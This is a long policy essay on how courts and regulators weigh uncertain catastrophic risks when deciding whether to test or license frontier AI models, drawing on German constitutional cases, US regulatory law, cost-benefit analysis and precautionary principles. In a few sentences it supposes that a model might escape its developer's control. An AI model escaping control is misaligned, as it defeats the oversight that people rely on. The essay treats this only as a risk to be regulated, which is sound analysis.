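Critics of balancing object that the two sides often have no common measure. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing them, so judges weigh arbitrarily or follow habit. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink thought balancing is ultimately subjective. If there is no agreed way to compare harm to democratic control with compliance costs, then calling one "serious" and the other "moderate" may only conceal a political preference.

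Alexy answers with a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke in which the magazine had also called the federal president a "born Citizen", so the court found that the harm to the officer was moderate at most and did not justify damages. It found that calling him a cripple was humiliating and seriously violated his rights, so it let the damages for that insult stand.

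Alexy argues that the judges needed only a common point of view, which the constitution provides, and a scale on which to rank the gains and losses. They did not have to convert dignity into a sum in marks. People can dispute the rankings, but they have to give reasons, and they are then disputing what the constitution requires. On this view, it is enough to make an ordinal comparison, which ranks things without measuring the distance between them.

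Ranking the grades by severity is enough to decide *Titanic*, where the interference was serious, the harm was moderate, and neither side's evidence was in doubt. The court would have reached the same result whether the grades were scored 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 10 and 100.

The reply fails when the evidence is much better on one side. Because the formula multiplies the grades by the reliability scores, the result then depends on the distances between grades as well as their order. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, a serious harm whose premises are not evidently false comes to 3/4 and is outweighed by a light burden of 1. With scores of 1, 10 and 100, it comes to 25 and outweighs a moderate burden of 10. With Alexy's own scores of 1, 2 and 4, it comes to 1, which equals a light burden and is outweighed by a moderate one. The ranking of harms is the same each time, yet if the testing duty is a moderate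 burden, it is lawful only with scores of 1, 10 and 100.

Alexy acknowledges that his numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument, and that the real premises are judgments about seriousness and reliability. But a judge reviewing an AI rule has to decide how serious a harm must be to make up for a given amount of doubt about it, and even a careful ranking of the harms doesn't answer that.

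### Three German cases

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) has dealt with poorly understood dangers several times. The cases on a nuclear reactor and a particle accelerator arose because someone wanted more protection. The pandemic case arose because people wanted fewer restrictions, as an AI developer challenging a rule would.

In 1972 the authorities granted the first construction permit for a prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar that would use plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Nobody could rule out a serious accident, and the administrative court that referred the case also feared what the industrial use of such reactors might do to civil liberties. It thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for them.

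In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) upheld a law that allowed a reactor to be licensed even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it had to be, but the judges did not set a numerical limit. The law required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges thought this open wording protected people better than a rigid standard, because the authorities had to keep adjusting their demands as knowledge improved.

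The court left parliament and the government to decide whether to develop breeder technology, since only the future would show whether it was useful or harmful. In return, the state had to make every effort to recognise dangers in time, and parliament might have to reconsider if unexpected developments called its decision into question. So the judges accepted an unquantified risk on condition that the authorities kept working to understand and reduce it.

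**The Large Hadron Collider.** A German woman living in Zurich feared that the new accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create small black holes that would swallow the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted the German government to press for a limit on the collision energy, at least until someone had empirically refuted the warning. The experiments would reach energies no laboratory had reached before, and one theory of gravity allowed for such black holes.

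Most physicists saw no danger. They expected any small black hole the collisions produced to evaporate at once. Cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. And if small black holes could destroy celestial bodies, white dwarfs and neutron stars could not exist.

The BVerfG (2010) set a strict standard for the state's duty to protect life. The larger the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and science must have "practically excluded" a catastrophe of apocalyptic proportions. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way such a catastrophe could happen, or experts cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and end any part it plays in the dangerous activity.

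The woman lost anyway, because she had not shown that her warning met even a minimum standard. The judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about," according to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). They held that anyone who warns of a harm must give such an account, however large the harm. For a doubt to be reasonable, the person raising it has to address attempts to refute it, and some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. If a bare prediction of disaster were enough, anyone could stop any experiment. The BVerfG distinguished Kalkar because everyone in that case had agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and disputed only whether engineers could contain it.

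Under the weight formula, a catastrophe counts for less as the evidence for it weakens, and a serious burden outweighs even extinction unless the evidence is reliable. The 2010 order instead gives an apocalyptic harm something close to priority once the warning meets a threshold of coherence and scientific support. A warning about an AI model would be more likely to meet that threshold if it included evidence for each step towards the harm and replies to the main objections.

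The order is weaker authority than it sounds, though. The court refused to hear the complaint, so it never had to apply its demanding standard for apocalyptic harm. It also did not have to weigh any company's rights against the duty to protect life, and it warned against safety demands so strict that they stifle research.

In April 2021 the German parliament passed a COVID-19 law, known as the "emergency brake", that imposed a night-time curfew and limits on private meetings in any district where the seven-day count of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. The disease was clearly dangerous, but nobody could say precisely how many infections a curfew would prevent on top of the other measures.

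In its *Bundesnotbremse I* decision of November 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld both restrictions. It said that factual uncertainty must not simply count against the people whose rights a law restricts. But where a law protects important interests and parliament can't form a reliable picture, judges check only whether parliament's forecast was tenable. The court found the forecast tenable and also took into account that the law applied only where infections were high and expired at the end of June 2021.

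This result is hard to reconcile with the weight formula. If a curfew is a serious interference (4) and merely tenable premises count as plausible (1/2), freedom of movement has a relative weight of 2 against a serious harm, and the law should have failed. One could avoid this outcome by calling the curfew a moderate interference, ranking life one step above freedom of movement, or treating the evidence as reliable. Each change produces a tie, which is enough to uphold the law.

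Alexy reasons backwards in this way about an older judgment on cannabis, in which the court upheld the criminal prohibition although the premises were only plausible. A serious harm scores at most 2 when the premises are only plausible, so he infers that the prohibition was at most a moderate interference with liberty. The court may have had to believe that, but it's an odd description of a law that can send people to prison. If the formula's inputs come from the verdict, the formula can't be used to check the verdict. Using it can still make judges say which input they are relying on. For instance, a court that upheld AI licensing on plausible evidence would have to admit that it ranked life above commercial freedom or thought the burden of licensing moderate.

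### Intangible harms as violations of rights

Regulators can measure a pollutant in micrograms per cubic metre, but they have no stable unit for intangible harms such as algorithmic bias or disinformation. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, argue that the EU's digital laws (the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act for online platforms, and the AI Act) assess such harms by their effect on constitutional rights and democracy, whereas older risk regulation relied on scientific measurement. The AI Act, for example, requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before certain high-risk AI systems go into use in fields such as justice and migration.

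This approach resembles Alexy's answer to the critics, since a constitutional right provides the common point of view for calling a harm light or serious. An official could grade a loss of democratic control as serious without giving it a value in euros. The approach is less useful for an AI-designed pathogen. Everyone already agrees that a pandemic would gravely violate the right to life, but they don't know how likely a given model is to contribute to one.

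Vargas and De Gregorio also somewhat overstate the contrast with older regulation. They associate precaution with physical harms that scientists can quantify, but the EU banned virginiamycin without knowing how much antibiotic resistance passed from animals to people. They do recognise precautionary elements in the AI Act, such as its outright prohibitions and the technical threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

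These digital laws leave much of the balancing to companies, because companies hold the data and understand the systems. Drug makers also produce most of the evidence about their products, but a public agency examines it and decides whether the products may be sold. Under the digital laws, public authorities more often step in after something has gone wrong. Vargas and De Gregorio concede that people's rights may suffer significantly before enforcement begins, that companies get considerable discretion, and that vague standards reduce legal certainty. Under the weight formula, a developer would rate both its own burden and the harm its model might do, and the regulator would often lack the data to dispute either rating.

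## The case for cost-benefit analysis

Unlike Alexy's weight formula, cost-benefit analysis has a separate term for the probability of a harm. Its supporters want governments to estimate that probability as far as the evidence allows, even for catastrophes that have never happened. They accept that the estimates will be rough. But a government can't avoid trading a rule's burdens against the danger it reduces, since doing nothing also has consequences, and they think a trade-off written down in numbers is easier to check than an official's unstated judgment.

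In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) compares policymaking to a bet that nobody can decline. A policymaker has to pick an option, even if it is "do nothing", and society is worse off if the pick is wrong. He borrows Milton Friedman's point that people act as if they had assigned a probability to everything. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think the chance of an attack that day is negligible, even if they insist that nobody can say how likely one is.

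He also cites the Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that refusing to assign consistent probabilities is irrational. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happens. Anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can lose money this way.

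These arguments show that a government has to choose, but not that its choice rests on a probability. A legislature might adopt licensing because it finds the worst case intolerable, with no view on how likely that case is. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would dream of acting on that number. Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for bad estimates is better ones, and that rules of thumb such as precaution suffer from the same human biases. Whether anyone can produce good estimates for AI is a separate dispute, and some cost-benefit methods don't need them.

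### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the probability of an AI catastrophe were 10%, the testing duty in the decision table would have an expected value of 0.9 × 990 + 0.1 × (−400) = 851. The expected value would be 800 with no rule and 420 with strict licensing, so a government that wanted the highest expected value would choose the testing duty.

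The best option changes with the probability:

| Probability of catastrophe | No rule | Testing duty | Strict licensing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 980 | 976 | 492 |
| 10% | 800 | 851 | 420 |
| 50% | 0 | 295 | 100 |
| 90% | −800 | −261 | −220 |

Having no rule is best at a probability of 1%, the testing duty at the two middle probabilities, and licensing at 90%. An official who can't choose among these probabilities can still ask where the best option changes.

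### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis means calculating how likely or large a harm must be for a rule to be worth its cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates it with a rule that costs $105 million a year and reduces pollution in rivers. Officials only need to judge whether the improvement is worth more than the rule's cost, not set an exact price for a clean river. As Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) points out, that judgment ultimately belongs to the president and the president's appointees, but analysts can use the break-even figure to make it easier.

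Sunstein recommends cost-benefit analysis when uncertainty is bounded. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts can't say where in that range the benefits fall, but the rule should go ahead because even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can count against regulation. If a new technology, perhaps some use of AI, does $500 million of harm and brings between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits, a ban would be a mistake.

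For the decision table, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. The expected values are:

- No rule: 1000(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 1000 − 2000*p*
- Testing duty: 990(1 − *p*) − 400*p* = 990 − 1390*p*
- Strict licensing: 500(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 500 − 800*p*

The testing duty beats having no rule when 990 − 1390*p* > 1000 − 2000*p*. This simplifies to 610*p* > 10, so *p* must exceed 10/610, or about 1.6%. Licensing beats the testing duty when 500 − 800*p* > 990 − 1390*p*. This simplifies to 590*p* > 490, so *p* must exceed 490/590, or about 83%.

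Sunstein's four candidate figures for the probability of horrific harm from AI, from 10% to 60%, all lie between these two thresholds. People who disagree that widely could therefore agree on the testing duty, as long as they accepted the payoffs. This is probably the best practical argument for the method. The method also makes positions easier to challenge, because legislators can be asked to defend the probabilities their votes imply. If they want the highest expected value, those who vote for licensing have to believe that catastrophe is more than 83% likely, and those who vote against the testing duty have to believe that it is less than 1.6% likely.

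Working through the algebra also helps officials avoid the easy mistake of comparing licensing only with no rule. Licensing is better than no rule whenever *p* exceeds 500/1200, or about 42%, so an official who made only that comparison would recommend licensing when *p* is 50%, even though the testing duty would be 195 units better.

The break-even probability depends on the other numbers in the table, which is based on the assumption that the testing duty reduces the loss in a catastrophe by 600 units. If the duty reduced the loss by only 60, the break-even probability would rise to 10/70, about 14%. If it reduced the loss by 6, the break-even probability would be 10/16, about 63%. Regulators may know as little about how well a new kind of safety test works as they do about the probability of a catastrophe. In that case, the break-even probability alone won't do much to help them decide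 whether to require the test.

Sunstein says the method fails under pure Knightian uncertainty. Suppose a technology brings $900 million in benefits and might cause any of a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, to which nobody can assign probabilities. Or suppose its costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or far more. In his bounded examples, every value in the range gave the same answer, but in these cases the break-even point lies somewhere inside the range, and nobody can say whether the true value is above or below it.

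One approach is to treat every possibility as equally likely, known as the principle of insufficient reason. In the decision table, each future would then have a probability of 50%, and the official would choose the testing duty. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since there is no more reason to think the probabilities equal than unequal. The result also depends on how the official lists the futures. If "catastrophe" is split into "pandemic" and "loss of control", each of the three futures gets a third, and the probability of catastrophe rises to two thirds even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

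Still, a government deciding on the testing duty doesn't need a narrow range. Knowing that the probability is above 2% would be enough, even if it could be as high as 80%. Someone who says that the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknowable may still be willing to say that it is above 2%.

### Guidance for effects without numbers

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003 and replaced in 2023. Under both versions, agencies should express effects in money where they can, in other units where they can't, and in words if neither is possible. The 1993 presidential order behind the guidance requires agencies to make a reasoned determination that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and it expressly counts benefits that are hard to quantify. So an agency may adopt a rule whose benefits it can't quantify if it explains why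 they justify the costs.

The replacement, OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), warns that when important effects have no monetary value, the option with the highest net benefit on paper may not be the best one, and relying on that figure can mislead. It says agencies should judge how these effects might change the ranking of the options, and "may also consider" a threshold analysis, also called break-even analysis. The 2003 text is firmer, saying that agencies *should* carry out a threshold analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important.

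Under the 2003 text, agencies should also provide a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more. Where the science is too uncertain for that, an agency can present several plausible scenarios without assigning them probabilities, and should consider doing more research before it makes the rule. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, criticizes this passage for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or use the results. An agency that followed it for frontier AI might have something like the decision table and no advice on how to choose.

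The versions also differ on how much future harms count today. The 2003 text has agencies discount future effects at 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 revision used 2% for the next several decades and lower rates after that. Preventing a $1 trillion loss fifty years from now is worth about $34 billion today at 7%, $228 billion at 3% and $372 billion at 2%. For a danger that might be decades away, the choice of rate could change the estimated benefit of preventing it more than anything an agency learns about AI.

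The 2003 version is in force. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed that January, directed the office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the old one. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office did so in February. The change reduced the calculated value of distant benefits, but it also restored the stronger advice to use break-even analysis.

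The European Commission's toolbox depends less on a single net figure. Besides cost-benefit analysis, officials can use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares what each option would cost to reach a given result, or multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option on several criteria so that an effect can count without having a price. Someone still has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. Where the results depend on uncertain assumptions, officials should test how much the results change under different assumptions.

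### Unquantified risk in US courts

US courts have dealt with missing numbers both when an agency regulated a danger and when it dismissed one.

In 1978 the federal workplace safety agency cut the limit on benzene in factory air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but the agency had no good figure for the harm at 10 parts per million or below. Its policy was to assume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The rule would have required industry to invest about $266 million in equipment, plus running costs.

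The Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980. No opinion had a majority, but the leading one, by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that the agency first had to find that existing exposure posed a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from chlorinated drinking water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. Stevens denied that this was a "mathematical straitjacket" and said the agency could rely on reputable scientific opinion and make cautious assumptions, even if that led to too much protection. Four dissenters objected that workers would now bear the risk whenever scientists could not estimate it.

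Unlike the agency in the Benzene case, the EU institutions won Pfizer, even though they did not know how often antibiotic resistance passed to people. But the Benzene case was about the wording of one workplace safety law. A year later, the Supreme Court held that the same law did not require the agency to weigh costs against benefits. Congress could write an AI law that required no finding of significant risk, or one that required a much stricter finding.

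In Baltimore Gas (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an agency's decision to treat an uncertain danger as zero. When licensing nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that long-lived waste would never leak once buried, although nobody had yet built a permanent repository. The agency had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and it had used overcautious figures elsewhere in the same calculation. The justices said that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

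The NRC was less successful in San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace (2006). It had approved a storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California and refused to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack, partly because nobody could quantify the risk. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning. The judges said that an agency can assess a risk in words, and that the NRC could not reasonably treat an attack as too speculative to discuss when it was already spending heavily to protect nuclear sites from terrorists.

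The victory was limited. The regulator did the study, found no significant impact, and won when the same court reviewed its work in 2011. Another appeals court had meanwhile held that such studies need not cover terrorism. Both nuclear cases arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study consequences but doesn't tell them what to decide. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference in cases under the Act.

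The Benzene case is more relevant to an agency that wants to restrict AI models. If its governing law required a finding of significant risk, the agency would need evidence of that risk, though not a precise probability. A decision not to restrict the models would be easier to defend, as long as the agency had considered the danger and given reasons.

### An ordinary calculation for catastrophes

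In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the standard US method of cost-benefit analysis, applied to the interests of Americans alive today, already justifies much more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Their conclusion contradicts the common assumption that cost-benefit analysis will favour doing little about unprecedented dangers.

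The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from an engineered pandemic and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of a world population of under 9 billion, is at least 17% this century, or about 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

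They list measures the US government could take, including better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They put the cost at under $400 billion over ten years and expect the measures to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To price that reduction, they use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to make small risks smaller. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That happens to be the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2021. The calculation then runs as follows:

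1. A reduction of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points (five ninths of 0.1).
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

Under these deliberately cautious assumptions, the benefit exceeds the cost by almost $250 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If one also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

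The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. They defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that match the current evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture, but it isn't evidence for it. Break-even analysis helps a little. Even on the cautious assumptions, the package pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so the true reduction could be more than a third smaller than they assume without changing the conclusion.

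The argument for spending on pandemic prevention is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about extinction. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures would cost. There is no such record for AI disasters, so the case for spending on AI safety relies much more on judgment.

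AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same cautious arithmetic, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. But this is mostly public money for research. Licensing or a halt would also delay any benefits from the models, including possible medical advances, and that loss could be many times larger. Shulman and Thornley's figures can still be used to assess such rules. Each hundredth of a percentage point off the risk over the decade is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so a rule that costs more than that has to achieve a bigger reduction.

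### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in what he called the dismal theorem.

He combined two assumptions. The first, standard in economics, is that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, so losses hurt more as a society approaches ruin. The second is that outcomes follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Phillips-Robins illustrates fat tails with US share prices, which once rose by 50.3% in a month. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution, the biggest gain in 150 years would have been about 16%.

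Suppose a loss of 2 units has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 4 a probability of 1/4, a loss of 8 a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each doubling of the loss instead cut its probability to a quarter, the total would be finite.

It can be very hard to tell from data whether a distribution has a thin tail or a fat one. Climate scientists have given a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between two and five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. With a normal distribution, there would be little chance of warming much above six degrees. With a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees would be above 1%. When the tail is fat enough, cost-benefit analysis implies that society should give up almost everything it produces to avoid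 the risk.

Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can't be infinite, because nothing worse than human extinction can happen and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. He admits that someone then has to decide how bad extinction is, and that the answer will depend heavily on that decision. If the testing duty in the decision table prevented a loss of a million units in a catastrophe instead of 600, the probability of a catastrophe at which the duty becomes worthwhile would fall from 1.6% to 0.001%.

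He concludes that officials should start with the calculation and treat its result as a sign of which direction to take. This approach seems right for a light rule like the testing duty, which would pass under a wide range of assumptions about extinction. It is less helpful for a halt, where the value placed on extinction could determine the result.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Even if every loss is finite, a very large one can dominate a calculation when its probability is tiny, which philosophers call fanaticism. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that price, a rule that cost $1 billion would be worth adopting if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 600,000, and hardly anyone could show that an AI rule *doesn't* do that. A government that reasoned this way might drop an air pollution programme that would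 almost certainly save thousands of lives to fund one that is very unlikely to prevent extinction.

Phillips-Robins uses a series of choices to show why ignoring small probabilities is unsatisfactory. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. Most would also accept a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. But after enough of these trades, the probability becomes tiny. Anyone who refuses to go that far has to say at which step a trivial fall in probability outweighed an enormous gain.

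His reply draws on Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a general expectation and adjust it as evidence comes in. Officials know roughly how much good regulations or research programmes usually do. A claim that a particular measure will save ten lives is easy to believe, but if someone claims on very uncertain evidence that it will save billions, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the analysis. In some versions of the mathematics, the expected benefit falls as the claimed benefit grows, because the claim's credibility drops faster than its size increases. He therefore wants officials who rely on a small chance of a huge benefit to give a plausible account in words as well.

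This handles the bare assertion that some machine might destroy the world, much like the German court's demand, in the particle accelerator case, for a coherent account of how the disaster would happen. It doesn't handle a small but well-supported probability. If careful testing showed that a model had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction, there would be no obvious error to correct, and the official would still have to decide whether to let that figure outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins accepts that long shots are sometimes worth it. The decision then depends on a judgment from outside the calculation, which is roughly what critics of cost-benefit analysis have long argued.

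### Costs that are easier to count

Another worry is that when officials have figures for a rule's costs but not for its benefits, the lightest rule will always look best, however dangerous the technology is. If an agency enters the 10 units that the testing duty costs and leaves blank the 600 it might save, the total is −10, and anyone who skims the summary will take the blank for a zero. On the same basis, licensing comes out at −500.

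Phillips-Robins found in 2022 that some of the climate models used by the US government left out extreme warming, and that no public regulatory assessment had tried to put a value on preventing bioterrorism or controlling hostile AI.

The 2025 executive order makes the imbalance worse. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the total cost of new regulations in the 2025 fiscal year, including repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, each agency gets a cost allowance. Benefits do not offset costs under this cap, so a testing duty that easily passed a break-even analysis would still count against the allowance. The order exempts national security functions, among others, and an AI rule might qualify.

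Livermore, in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), thinks the timing of the analysis matters more than its methods. The White House reviews rules that agencies have decided to propose. It doesn't normally review a decision to propose nothing, although he thinks inaction is far more likely than a badly designed rule to contribute to a catastrophe. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore stop a bad AI rule but can rarely prompt a good one. He proposes a regular review in which officials would look for catastrophic risks across the government and identify measures worth their cost. George W. Bush's administration set a precedent with its "prompt letters", which urged agencies to take up worthwhile measures they had neglected.

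Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can accept most of this, since the complaint is about calculations that officials left unfinished. They can add that some costs of regulation are also hard to count. If licensing delayed a model that would have helped find a cure for a disease, the patients who died in the meantime would not appear in any company's compliance budget. A break-even figure for the testing duty could omit such losses as easily as it omits the harm a disinformation campaign does to democracy, so an agency that publishes such a figure should list the costs and benefits it leaves out.

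## The case for precaution

A government that has no idea whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is above or below 1.6% can't use the break-even figure for the testing duty. Supporters of precaution think such a government can still choose sensibly by looking at how bad the outcomes could be. They disagree about how far to take this approach, and some of their disputes with critics arise because people use "precaution" for two different claims.

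### Weak and strong precaution

Weak precaution holds that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. The standard wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

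Strong precaution treats an uncertain threat as a positive reason to act, and in its strictest form the worst possible outcome determines what to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. They did not include the Rio condition that measures be cost-effective.

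Critics call weak precaution trivial, since hardly anyone demands absolute proof before acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that weak precaution rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever the numbers are missing. A ministry would violate this principle if it refused to discuss model testing until someone supplied the probability of a catastrophe. Regulators made the same mistake when they disregarded warnings about asbestos because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease.

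EU courts apply something close to weak precaution when they let an authority act on incomplete science. But weak precaution is compatible with a halt, a disclosure rule or no action at all, so a government needs a stronger claim to choose between testing and licensing.

### Rawls's argument for maximin

Maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the most precise version of strong precaution. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. The first ends with either winning $100 or being shot, and the second with either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second, which seems sensible if nobody knows the odds. If the chance of being shot were one in ten million and the slap were nearly certain, the first might be better.

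The argument behind the rule comes from John Rawls, who was asking which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. As Sunstein sets it out, Rawls thought maximin plausible under three conditions:

1. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
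3. The rejected options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

If reliable probabilities existed, a chooser who used maximin would be ignoring useful information. If the possible gains mattered, choosing the safe option would mean giving up something valuable, and if the worst outcome were bearable, the gamble might be worth taking. But when there are no reliable probabilities, the possible gains matter little and the worst outcome is unbearable, a chooser who gambles has little to win and a great deal to lose. Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for these special circumstances, not as a general rule.

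In 2006 Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. He argued that climate change met them, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He added a fourth condition, that the threat be credible. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) notes that writers increasingly defend such a principle, limited to catastrophes.

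### Unacceptable outcomes and credible threats

People disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose for now that nobody can. Frontier AI then meets the first condition.

Human extinction is an outcome that one can hardly accept. But the option maximin picks must also have a worst outcome that people can live with, and no rule for AI guarantees one. A licensed model might still escape its developer's control, and a halt in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about pandemics, where policies can make disaster less likely but can't rule it out.

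This is a problem for maximin, which ignores likelihood. If extinction remains possible under every option, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin produces a tie. A common tie-breaker compares the next-worst outcomes. In a decision table with two futures, that would favour having no AI rule, which has the best payoff if AI proves benign. So anyone who uses maximin to defend an AI rule has to show that the rule would make the worst outcome less bad, for instance by containing an accident. The invented payoffs in the decision table assume that it would.

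Credibility matters because people can imagine a disaster following from almost anything. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that a doom scenario must be minimally plausible before it warrants precautions, which Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can set such a threshold without probabilities, and that officials who had them might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. But David Resnik, another defender of precaution, thinks scientists can judge whether a threat is plausible by its coherence, precedents and how well it explains the evidence. If tests showed that a model could help a novice through each step of making a pathogen, the threat would be plausible in this sense, even if nobody knew how many novices would try.

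The philosopher Huw Price, who used to direct a Cambridge centre on existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure could be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He applies this to AI. His cautionary example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100.

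Price proposes the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole human species. That limit is hard to apply because nobody has said whether the equivalent of a flight is a year, a new model or a single conversation. His argument about the burden of proof is more useful. He accepts that leading scientists disagree about the danger, but thinks those who dismiss it need to be much more certain than those who warn of it, because their mistake would do far more harm.

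Germany's constitutional court also held, in the particle accelerator case, that a larger harm justifies action at a lower probability, but it required the person raising the alarm to explain how the harm would come about. Price relies more on the standing of the scientists who are worried. His argument is about which dangers deserve attention, and a danger that deserves attention might still be a poor reason for strict licensing if licensing did little to reduce it.

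### What caution would give up

The second condition causes the most difficulty for AI, because a cautious government might forgo enormous gains. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits for wealth, health and safety. He doesn't give figures, and it's not clear that anyone could, since the benefits of unbuilt models are about as uncertain as the harms.

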